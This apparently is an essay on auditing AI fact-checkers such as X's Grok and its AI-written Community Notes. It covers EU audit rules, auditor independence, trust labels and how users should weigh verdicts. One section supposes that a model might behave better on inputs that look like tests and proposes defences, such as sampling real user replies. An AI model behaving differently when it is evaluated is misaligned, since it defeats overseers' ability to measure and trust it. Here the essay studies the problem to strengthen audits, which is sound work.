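A dated log of versions would show users when an old result had stopped applying. Each entry should give the date and what changed in the model, prompt or search tools. It should also include a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. An auditor with access to X's servers could compare the logged fingerprint with that of the prompt in use and confirm that the bot was running the published prompt.

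X has shown it can stop changing a system long enough for researchers to measure it. For four weeks in June 2026, it paused updates to the Community Writer's code and models, and to the feeds of posts, while Miller and colleagues collected data.

### What X's open data already allows

Community Notes is much more open than Grok. The public release that Wack and Warren used contains 3,133,544 notes and 235,338,530 ratings, along with a record of how each note's status has changed. The scoring code is also public. Wack and Warren found in it the setting that stops X from displaying a note that confirms a post is accurate, and anyone can check their finding against the same code.

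Outsiders have also measured the accuracy of notes. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, which found that 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. The study predates X's AI note writers, so its result can't be applied to AI-written notes.

But the open data did not make clear who ran the accounts. According to DiResta and her co-authors, X's preprint, its published code and a thread by one of its engineers revealed that X itself operated most of the AI writers.

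The public also gets the data late. X releases the status of notes after 48 hours, and Indicator, which runs a public tracker of AI-written notes, warned in February 2026 that the data occasionally stops without explanation. Indicator also noted that Meta and TikTok copied Community Notes without being as open with their data. There is no comparable release for Grok's replies, so Wack and Warren had to find them with a commercial social media tool. They could publish only identifiers and coded results, not the text. If a post disappears, other researchers can't check how Wack and Warren coded it.

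### Audits under European law

The strongest existing basis for auditing Grok is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create for society, including for civic debate, and try to reduce them. They must also pay for an independent audit every year, as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) explains. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the audit report must recommend changes, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

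Of the auditors of the first 19 platforms, only FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, reached negative conclusions about how a company managed these risks. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that FTI found X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks, and that X couldn't produce one assessment it said existed. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the European Commission was still investigating and might interpret the law differently. It then hired another firm, BDO.

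BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 requirements for the period to June 2025. It gives no opinion on ten of them, including the main duties on risk and researchers' access to public data, so the audit was least informative on the subjects that the Commission doubted most. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold judgement, in many cases, on anything the Commission is investigating. Another 14 requirements had not come up during the period, so BDO checked only how X had planned to meet them.

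In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), Vergnolle reports that none of X's three annual risk assessments covered Grok as a potential risk, although X had built it into the platform. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026), Scott and Jahangir found that X's 2026 assessment mentions sexual images made with AI, but mostly treats them as something people create elsewhere.

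The Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*. The case focuses on harms such as sexualised images, not wrong verdicts, but a ruling that Grok falls within X's duties would make it harder to leave its fact-checking out of future assessments. That question of scope doesn't arise for ChatGPT, because the Commission has placed it under the DSA's strictest rules as a service in its own right. It must comply by the end of December 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*.

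The DSA also gives researchers rights to data, which may matter more than the yearly audits. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its terms barred researchers from collecting public posts automatically, according to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. The Commission also found that X had set narrow eligibility rules, delayed applications and imposed tight limits on use, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. Anyone trying to collect thousands of Grok's replies would face the same obstacles.

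In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix this. X agreed to process applications faster, provide public data for free, and stop using its terms to prevent eligible researchers from collecting it. It has six months to make these changes and must then submit an outside audit of them. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) also reports that the Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, considered the audit measures insufficient.

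X is asking an EU court to annul the decision. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case, as Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. Researchers therefore can't yet rely on the promised access.

Rules adopted in July 2025 go further and let researchers approved by a national regulator study platforms' internal data. Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms* lists X among the companies covered. In principle, a researcher studying risks to public debate could ask for a random sample of Grok's replies, including deleted ones. This is the closest thing in current law to the track-record audit described above, although X could argue that the rules don't cover Grok.

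### What codes and state laws leave out

Professional fact-checkers already have a system of outside review. The International Fact-Checking Network, part of the Poynter Institute, has run a code of principles since 2016. Organisations that sign it commit to being fair, disclosing their sources, funding and methods, and correcting their mistakes honestly. An outside assessor reviews each applicant, and the network publishes the assessment.

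The code would improve Grok's replies if X followed it. Most replies name no source, and users have no obvious way to find a list of verdicts the company has corrected. But assessors mostly examine an organisation's practices and don't grade a random sample of its verdicts, so a signatory can follow the whole code without anyone knowing its error rate. The commitment to independence would also be awkward to apply to a bot owned by a politically active billionaire.

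State laws on AI developers in the United States are mainly about preventing catastrophic harm and reporting serious safety incidents. Illinois passed the first one to require yearly independent audits of the largest developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A company could meet such requirements in full even if its chatbot misjudged a third of the posts people asked about.

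### The company pays its own auditor

X's change of auditor is the obvious objection to relying on audits, because a firm that criticises its client may lose the contract, and other firms will notice. KPMG (2026) found that negative opinions in DSA audits fell from 11% to 6% in a year, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. Platforms may have improved, but auditors may have become more lenient, and KPMG is one of those auditors. Albert adds that the British regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years, in work unrelated to X.

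Companies don't always get a favorable result from the auditors they pay. FTI also audits the pornography site Pornhub, and has rated it non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row, according to Scott and Jahangir. But this depends on the client keeping a critical auditor, and X did not.

A better answer is to stop the company from choosing its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then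 polluted less.

The same arrangement would suit AI fact-checkers. Platforms would pay into a fund, a regulator would assign the auditors, and a second panel would regrade some of the replies. Judgements about political claims are harder to repeat than chimney readings, so the second panel would catch less than repeat chimney readings do, but it would still catch an auditor who made up the results.

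### A system that behaves better when tested

Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only then. Researchers exposed this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. A company could similarly give an auditor a better version of its bot than the public uses, or a model might respond differently to questions that look like a test.

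Auditors can remove most of this risk by using replies the bot has already given to ordinary users, because neither the company nor the model could have singled out the ones an auditor would later pick. The auditor should choose the month at random and announce it only after it ends, so that the company can't spend extra on searches during that month. There may be too few real requests to supply matched claims about the owner, so testers can submit those from ordinary accounts over several weeks.

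The company could still edit its logs. An auditor can check them against public replies that outsiders collected at the time, such as those whose identifiers Wack and Warren have published. If any of those replies are missing from the logs, the logs are incomplete.

### The user still has to trust the auditor

With an audit, laypeople have to decide whether to trust whoever tested Grok instead of Grok itself. This is Levy's problem again, and BDO's report illustrates it. BDO states that only X and the regulators should use the report, which excludes laypeople, and it accepts no responsibility to anyone but X unless it has agreed otherwise in writing. X was also responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing the benchmarks.

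An auditor can reduce how much trust a user needs but can't eliminate it. If the auditor publishes the sampled posts, verdicts and grades, anyone can regrade the verdicts, including people who suspect the auditor of bias. The auditor can also publish separate scores from the panel's conservative and liberal members. Suppose one group finds Grok right 81% of the time and the other 78%. A user who trusts only one group can use that group's score. If the scores are 85% and 62%, she learns that the verdicts are contested and that a single average would have misled her.

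The panel works only if users accept that at least one of its members shares their outlook. It will not persuade someone who thinks every professional is corrupt. But it requires much less trust from a sceptic than a report by one firm that the platform hired.

Secrecy makes such checks harder. The Commission refused to consider releasing X's risk report to a journalist, citing its own investigation, the audit and X's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman found this unreasonable, according to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*. X has since published a version with parts blacked out, and the Ombudsman wants the Commission to judge for itself whether those parts should stay hidden.

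### When openness distorts the work

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes a different objection in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022). Experts often have reasons that outsiders can't understand. If they must justify their decisions to the public, they may invent simpler reasons that people will accept, or avoid decisions they can't explain to a layperson. Either way, they use less of their expertise. Nguyen still sees value in openness because it exposes bias and corruption, but he argues that its supporters tend to overlook this harm.

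An experienced investigator may recognise a fake video from the way the smoke moves, without being able to prove it in two sentences. If an audit rewarded only verdicts with a link, a system would learn to avoid such cases or to add a loosely related article. The loosely related links would do harm, because links raise people's trust even when nobody opens them.

Community Notes already shows how a public measure can shape a system. X's note writer favours posts that are likely to earn a Helpful note, and it deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three or four ratings. Miller and colleagues reasonably defend the deletions as a way to save volunteers' time, but an accurate note on a divisive subject may look hopeless after four ratings.

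Part of the solution is to ask the system for less explanation and measure its results instead. An auditor can count how often its verdicts on videos are right, even if its replies don't include proof that a layperson can follow. Specialists can examine confidential material, such as detection methods that would help forgers, and publish only their conclusions and error rates. Users then have to trust the specialists on those points.

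Auditors should also score several things and keep the test posts secret until after the audit. This would make it harder for a company to improve its score without improving its verdicts. Some pressure to please the auditor will remain, and I expect it to be strongest on whichever figure newspapers quote.

### How people read a seal of approval

Few users will read an 86-page audit report like BDO's, so most will see only a label. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 people for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023) and found that a certification label increased their trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. The study did not test whether the labeled systems deserved more trust.

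Certified services may deserve less trust than uncertified ones. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) compared websites with and without a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from a seal, and the requirements were too weak to keep them out. A competing seal with stricter rules did somewhat better.

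X's blue checkmark also kept its look after its meaning changed. Users had learned that it meant the company had confirmed who was behind a notable account, but X began selling it to subscribers. The Commission fined X in December 2025 partly for this, because the mark exposed people to scams and impersonators.

A label can also mislead when everyone involved is honest. BDO's overall opinion on X was "Negative", mainly because BDO had not tested the ten requirements under investigation. BDO explained that the opinion would have been "Positive with comments" if it had been able to judge them, but most people would take "Negative" to mean that X had failed.

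Some labels have little effect. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects*, gave Americans a browser extension that showed ratings of news sites beside links in their search results and social media feeds. On average, the extension didn't improve the quality of the news they read or correct their false beliefs, though the people who read the most unreliable news did improve somewhat.

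A useful label for Grok would therefore need numbers and a date instead of a badge. It might read "Right on 79% of 683 replies sampled in March, give or take 3 points. Images: 58%. Model changed since: yes." The margin of error shouldn't put many people off. In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range reduced trust in a figure only slightly. Nobody seems to have tested whether users would act on the separate score for images, which could have stopped some of them from believing the airport video.

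## When is it reasonable to rely on a verdict today?

Nobody has yet audited Grok in that way, so a user who doubts a post tonight has to decide without a label. Instead of believing the verdict, she could ignore the post, search for herself, or wait for a professional fact-check or a Helpful note. Relying on Grok is reasonable when it serves her better than those alternatives, given how much time she has and how harmful a mistake would be. Even a mediocre system can be her best option if she needs an answer right away, but if she has until morning, waiting can be better than relying on a fairly good one.

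### What a verdict competes with

| Option | When she can use it | How long it takes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the question open | Always | No time | She learns nothing |
| Ask Grok | On almost any post, though only paying subscribers get replies at busy times | About a minute | She doesn't know how accurate it is on her question |
| Search for herself | When someone reliable has already published on the subject | A few minutes | She has to recognise the reliable source |
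| Read a professional fact-check | When a claim has spread far enough for a newsroom to take it up | Usually hours or days | Few of them confirm accurate claims |
| Read a Helpful note | On about 3% of the posts people ask Grok about | Typically about seven hours after the first question | It can never confirm a post |

Users probably undervalue the option of having no opinion about a claim. Most doubtful posts don't require them to do anything, and someone who isn't going to vote or spend money based on a claim, or repeat it, loses nothing by leaving it undecided.

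Professional fact-checks are strongest on false claims that keep coming back. *Fact Checking Midterms* (Duke, 2026) describes a joint weekly newsletter that several organisations started to publish their election work before the American midterm elections of November 2026. It is useful for checking a rumour that has been circulating for a month, but can't help with one that started an hour ago.

Sometimes a Helpful note on a post conflicts with a reply from Grok. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) cites an early version of the study by Renault and colleagues, in which Grok and Perplexity's bot rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had called misleading. Some of those notes may have been wrong. But the note deserves more weight, because raters who usually disagree with each other found it helpful, while nobody reviewed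 Grok's reply.

She can also ask Grok which official document gives a figure and then read the document. She is then using Grok as a search engine and needs to trust it much less.

### What a verdict adds to what she already knew

How far a verdict should change her mind depends on how likely the claim was before she asked. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time on true claims and 80% of the time on false ones. If the notes in the comparison above were right, that is slightly generous to the bots on false posts. Let *q* be the probability that the claim is true before she sees the verdict. After the system answers "true", the probability is

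0.8*q* / (0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*))

This gives 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%, for a claim that started at even odds, and 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or 17%, for a claim that started at 5%.

The second figure is so low because false claims far outnumber true ones. Out of 1,000 claims that each have a 5% chance of being true, about 50 are true and 950 are false. The system correctly labels 40 of the true claims "true", but it also gives that label to 190 of the false ones, so only 40 of its 230 "true" verdicts are right.

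| Chance that the claim is true before asking | After the verdict "true" | After the verdict "false" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 1% |
| 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 70% | 90% | 37% |
| 95% | 99% | 83% |

The last row matters too. If Grok rejects something that almost everyone with relevant knowledge accepts, the claim is still probably true.

Even odds of being true are a sensible starting point for a typical doubted post. Grok answered "true" to 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict, and a system with 80% accuracy would do the same if about 52% of the posts were accurate. A much lower starting estimate makes sense when only one account is reporting enormous news, such as the sudden death of a head of state.

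A user needs a better reason to start with low trust in a verdict than disliking the claim. Wack and Warren cite Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles, which found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news. A user who doubts too readily will also dismiss correct "true" verdicts.

Greater accuracy helps less than one might expect with unlikely claims. If a claim has a 5% chance of being true, a "true" verdict from a system that is right 95% of the time raises that chance only to 50%. The system would have to be right about 99.4% of the time to raise it to 90%, so for very surprising claims the user needs the underlying evidence as well as a verdict.

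### How sure she needs to be

Whether 80% is enough depends on what she plans to do. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *B* what she gains by acting on it if it is true, and *C* what she loses by acting on it if it is false. Compared with doing nothing, acting is worth on average

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is positive when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

If acting on a false claim would do nine times as much harm as acting on a true one would do good, she needs to be more than 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%, sure before she acts. Repeating an accusation against a neighbour could easily meet that condition, because a false accusation may ruin the neighbour's reputation and she gains little from repeating a true one. If the system is right 80% of the time and she thought the accusation was as likely to be true as false, a "true" verdict would leave her only 80% sure. To reach 90%, she would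 have to have thought it about 69% likely before she asked.

Other decisions need much less certainty. Suppose a driver sees a post claiming that a road has flooded. A detour would add 5 minutes to her trip, and driving into the flood would add an hour. The detour therefore wastes 5 minutes if the claim is false and saves 55 if it is true. It is worth taking if the probability that the claim is true exceeds 5 / (5 + 55), or about 8%. She should take it even if the claim is only 17% likely after the verdict.

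Most people can't put exact numbers on their losses, but they can usually tell whether a mistake would be trivial or serious. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. If acting tomorrow would be just as useful, a person loses almost nothing by waiting for better evidence.

### A procedure, with the cheapest steps first

1. **Decide what depends on the claim.** If nothing does, she can leave it open and stop. If a mistake would be expensive, she should settle how sure she needs to be before she reads the verdict.
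2. **Ask whether the matter is settled or still unfolding.** Grok does worst on breaking news, especially pictures and videos, so she should wait if she can.
3. **Ask whether the claim affects the platform's owner.** If it affects Musk, his companies, their rivals or his political allies, she should use Grok only to find links.
4. **Open one cited source.** She should choose the link that the verdict depends on most, and check that it supports this particular claim. If there is no link, she can ask for one.
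5. **Look for a source that the platform does not run.** A Community Note written by X's own AI system doesn't count, and neither does Grokipedia.

The first three steps take seconds and require no knowledge of the subject. It is better to do them before reading the verdict, because participants in the experiments by He and colleagues moved towards a chatbot's verdict even when it was wrong. She can stop once she is sure enough for her purpose, or once it is clear that she won't be today.

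The fifth step is the hardest, because she has to judge a source she may never have heard of.

### Lateral reading

Professional fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar page by lateral reading. They leave it almost at once and open new tabs to see what others say about whoever runs it. Most people instead study the page itself, including its design, its tone and how it describes itself.

Researchers at Stanford found that suspect websites fooled professional historians and college students far more easily than professional fact-checkers. *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) gives the example of the International Life Sciences Institute, whose website describes it as a global non-profit that supplies science to improve health. A few seconds of searching elsewhere reveals that giant food corporations back it, which someone could miss even after reading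 the institute's entire site.

*Can You Tell Me?* (2026) describes an everyday version called SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. It also describes click restraint, which means looking through the search results before opening one.

Carefully rereading Grok's reply, like studying a suspect website, is a poor way to check a claim, because a wrong answer can be as well written as a right one. Users will learn more by searching for the outlet Grok cites or for other coverage of the claim. It is better to do this in a separate tab, because a user who asks Grok whether its source is reliable is still depending on Grok.

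Several experiments have tested whether people can learn the technique. The one Andrews describes involved about 500 students in six American high schools. Half of them had six 50-minute lessons, and the rest followed the usual course. By the end of the semester, the students who had the lessons had doubled their scores on a test of spotting dubious websites, but they still earned only half of the possible points. The researchers' own group had written the curriculum.

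In *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues taught lateral reading to 2,278 middle and high school students. They compared 316 of them with 287 students in matched control classes and found that the lessons increased both the preference for lateral reading and its use. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) added similar lessons to an online college nutrition course, and students read laterally more often afterwards.

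Students' reports of their own habits changed much less. In *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies*, a study of a college civics course, 136 students who took the lessons rated how often they used such strategies at 3.36 out of 5 beforehand and 3.54 afterwards. Ratings from the 94 students who did not take the lessons went from 3.22 to 3.28.

Few users of X will take a course, so the shorter test in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2022) is closer to their situation. In two experiments, 5,387 people saw an imitation Facebook post about science, could leave the page to search, and rated how valid the claim was. Some first saw a pop-up recommending lateral reading and click restraint. Others could double their fee by rating the claim correctly. In the first experiment, the typical participant finished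 in five minutes, including a questionnaire.

Payment made people more accurate overall, but the pop-up helped only when they did not know the source. The two together worked better than either alone. These results fit both sides of the dispute between Anderson and Levy. Payment gave people a reason to use the ability Anderson thought they had, and the pop-up's advice made little difference when they already had an opinion of the source, as Levy would expect.

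None of these experiments asked people to judge a chatbot's reply. The students were also being tested, so they had a reason to try hard that someone scrolling through X may not have.

### A settled statistic

Suppose a user sees a post claiming that murders in her city fell by a fifth last year. She wants to mention it to a friend, and Grok answers "true", citing the police department's annual report.

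Little depends on the claim, the year is over, and Musk has no obvious stake in it. If she started at even odds, the verdict makes the claim about 80% likely, so she can reasonably stop checking and tell her friend that it seems to be right.

If she wanted to use the figure at a public meeting, a mistake would do more harm, so she should open the report and check that both totals cover the same area and whole years. An unfinished second year would exaggerate the fall. If the report gives 250 murders one year and 200 the next, she has the evidence and no longer needs the verdict. She might also look for a local newspaper's count, because the police have a stake in the figure too.

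### A video from the first day of a war

A war began this morning, and a user wants to share a posted video of an explosion that supposedly happened an hour ago. Grok calls the video genuine and cites several news reports about the fighting.

Suppose that 30% of dramatic videos like this are genuine, and that Grok judges 60% of them correctly, whether they are genuine or not. Both figures are guesses. If Grok says the video is genuine, the probability that it is rises only from 30% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28), or about 39%. That is far below the 90% she would need if spreading a fake were nine times as bad as sharing a real video is good, and she loses almost nothing by waiting until tomorrow.

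If she doesn't want to wait, she can search for other copies of the video, including on X, where a copy may have a Community Note that the original lacks. ProPublica examined 2,000 posts from the Israel-Hamas war in 2023 that made debunked claims, and found that some images and videos had a note on one post but not on another.

A "false" verdict deserves the same caution. The AI note writer that misdated the Boston protest video later posted a correction with a screenshot of its mistaken note, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, so people who waited got the right answer.

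Someone who lives in the city reportedly under attack must instead decide whether to take shelter. If failing to shelter from a real attack is 50 times as bad as sheltering needlessly, she should go once the chance that the attack is real exceeds about 2%, so even a doubtful video is reason enough. She should also look for an official warning, but she shouldn't wait for one before moving.

### A claim about the platform's owner

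In October 2026, people could read that X's Community Notes had missed 93% of false claims about the midterm elections, including some from Musk. Suppose a user wants to quote this in a letter to a newspaper and asks Grok whether it is true.

The claim is about Musk and his platform, so she should ignore the verdict and use only the links. They might lead her to *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times. It reports NewsGuard's finding that the programme failed to flag "93.1% of false claims" about the elections. Only 13 of the posts NewsGuard identified had notes. Musk had advanced at least four of the false claims, none of which carried a note. X did not respond to AFP.

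The user should write "93% of posts" in her letter, not "93% of claims", because IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) describes the figure as a share of posts. The article adds that posts spreading 23 of 27 false claims, or 85% of the claims, went unflagged. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) notes that AFP gave no sample size, dates or method. If 13 posts with notes made up the other 6.9%, NewsGuard must have examined about 188 posts.

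She should also consider AFP's interests. AFP works for Meta's professional fact-checking programme, which Meta has already replaced with notes in the United States and may replace elsewhere. That gives AFP a possible reason to welcome bad news about notes. But if she finds Musk's four posts, she can see whether they carry notes, so she doesn't have to trust AFP, NewsGuard or Grok on that point.

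### Why a missing note is not an endorsement

The lack of a note is also weak evidence that a post is accurate. NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false posts in the sample.

Accurate posts rarely have notes either. Among the posts that Grok judged accurate, Wack and Warren found that fewer than 2% displayed a note calling them misleading. Suppose, then, that 98% of accurate posts and 93.1% of false ones have no note. A post that was 50% likely to be accurate becomes

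0.98 / (0.98 + 0.931) ≈ 51%

likely once the user sees that it has no note, so she has learned almost nothing.

NewsGuard looked only at false claims about one election, and notes may do better on other subjects, but earlier counts are not much more encouraging. Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* covers 894 posts on X that European professional fact-checkers had found false or misleading. X had shown a note or warning label on 11.7% of them, 19.5% had disappeared, and 68.8% showed no sign of action. About 85% of the posts still online therefore had no note or label. With that figure, the same calculation gives 53% instead of 51%. In ProPublica's review, about 80% of the debunked posts had no note.

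Often someone has written a note, but X doesn't display it. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Rated Not Helpful* (2024), 209 of 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election had accurate notes that X did not show to all users. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta counted about fifty notes correcting the false rumour about the Los Angeles vote count, and none of them appeared.

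Users may also be writing fewer notes. Glauser reports that submissions fell substantially around the time X introduced the Grok bot in March 2025. The timing doesn't prove that Grok caused the drop, but people who can get an answer in a minute have less reason to write a note and wait for others to rate it.

This is a pity, because notes work fairly well once they appear. In a *Nature Communications* study of 237,180 posts with proposed notes, displayed notes reduced later spread by 61.2% on average, according to EconoTimes. The effect was weaker for political posts and posts from prominent accounts.

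On Meta's platforms, a missing note is even weaker evidence that a post is accurate. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the midterms. Meta put the average at about 240 a day across all three. Only a quarter of the notes collected were about American politics, and many added opinions or needless context instead of checking a fact.

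Even people who know that notes are rare may take a missing note as a sign that a post is accurate. In 2020 experiments cited by Wack and Warren, Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. Readers may assume that somebody has checked the headlines without warnings too. That assumption becomes more tempting as X's notes look better.

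Warnings can also make people too suspicious. Wack and Warren cite survey experiments by Hoes and colleagues, in which fact-checks, media literacy lessons and news coverage of misinformation reduced belief in false information but also made accurate information seem less credible. A user who learns that most false posts never get a note should not doubt every post without one, but return to how likely the claim seemed before she looked for a note.
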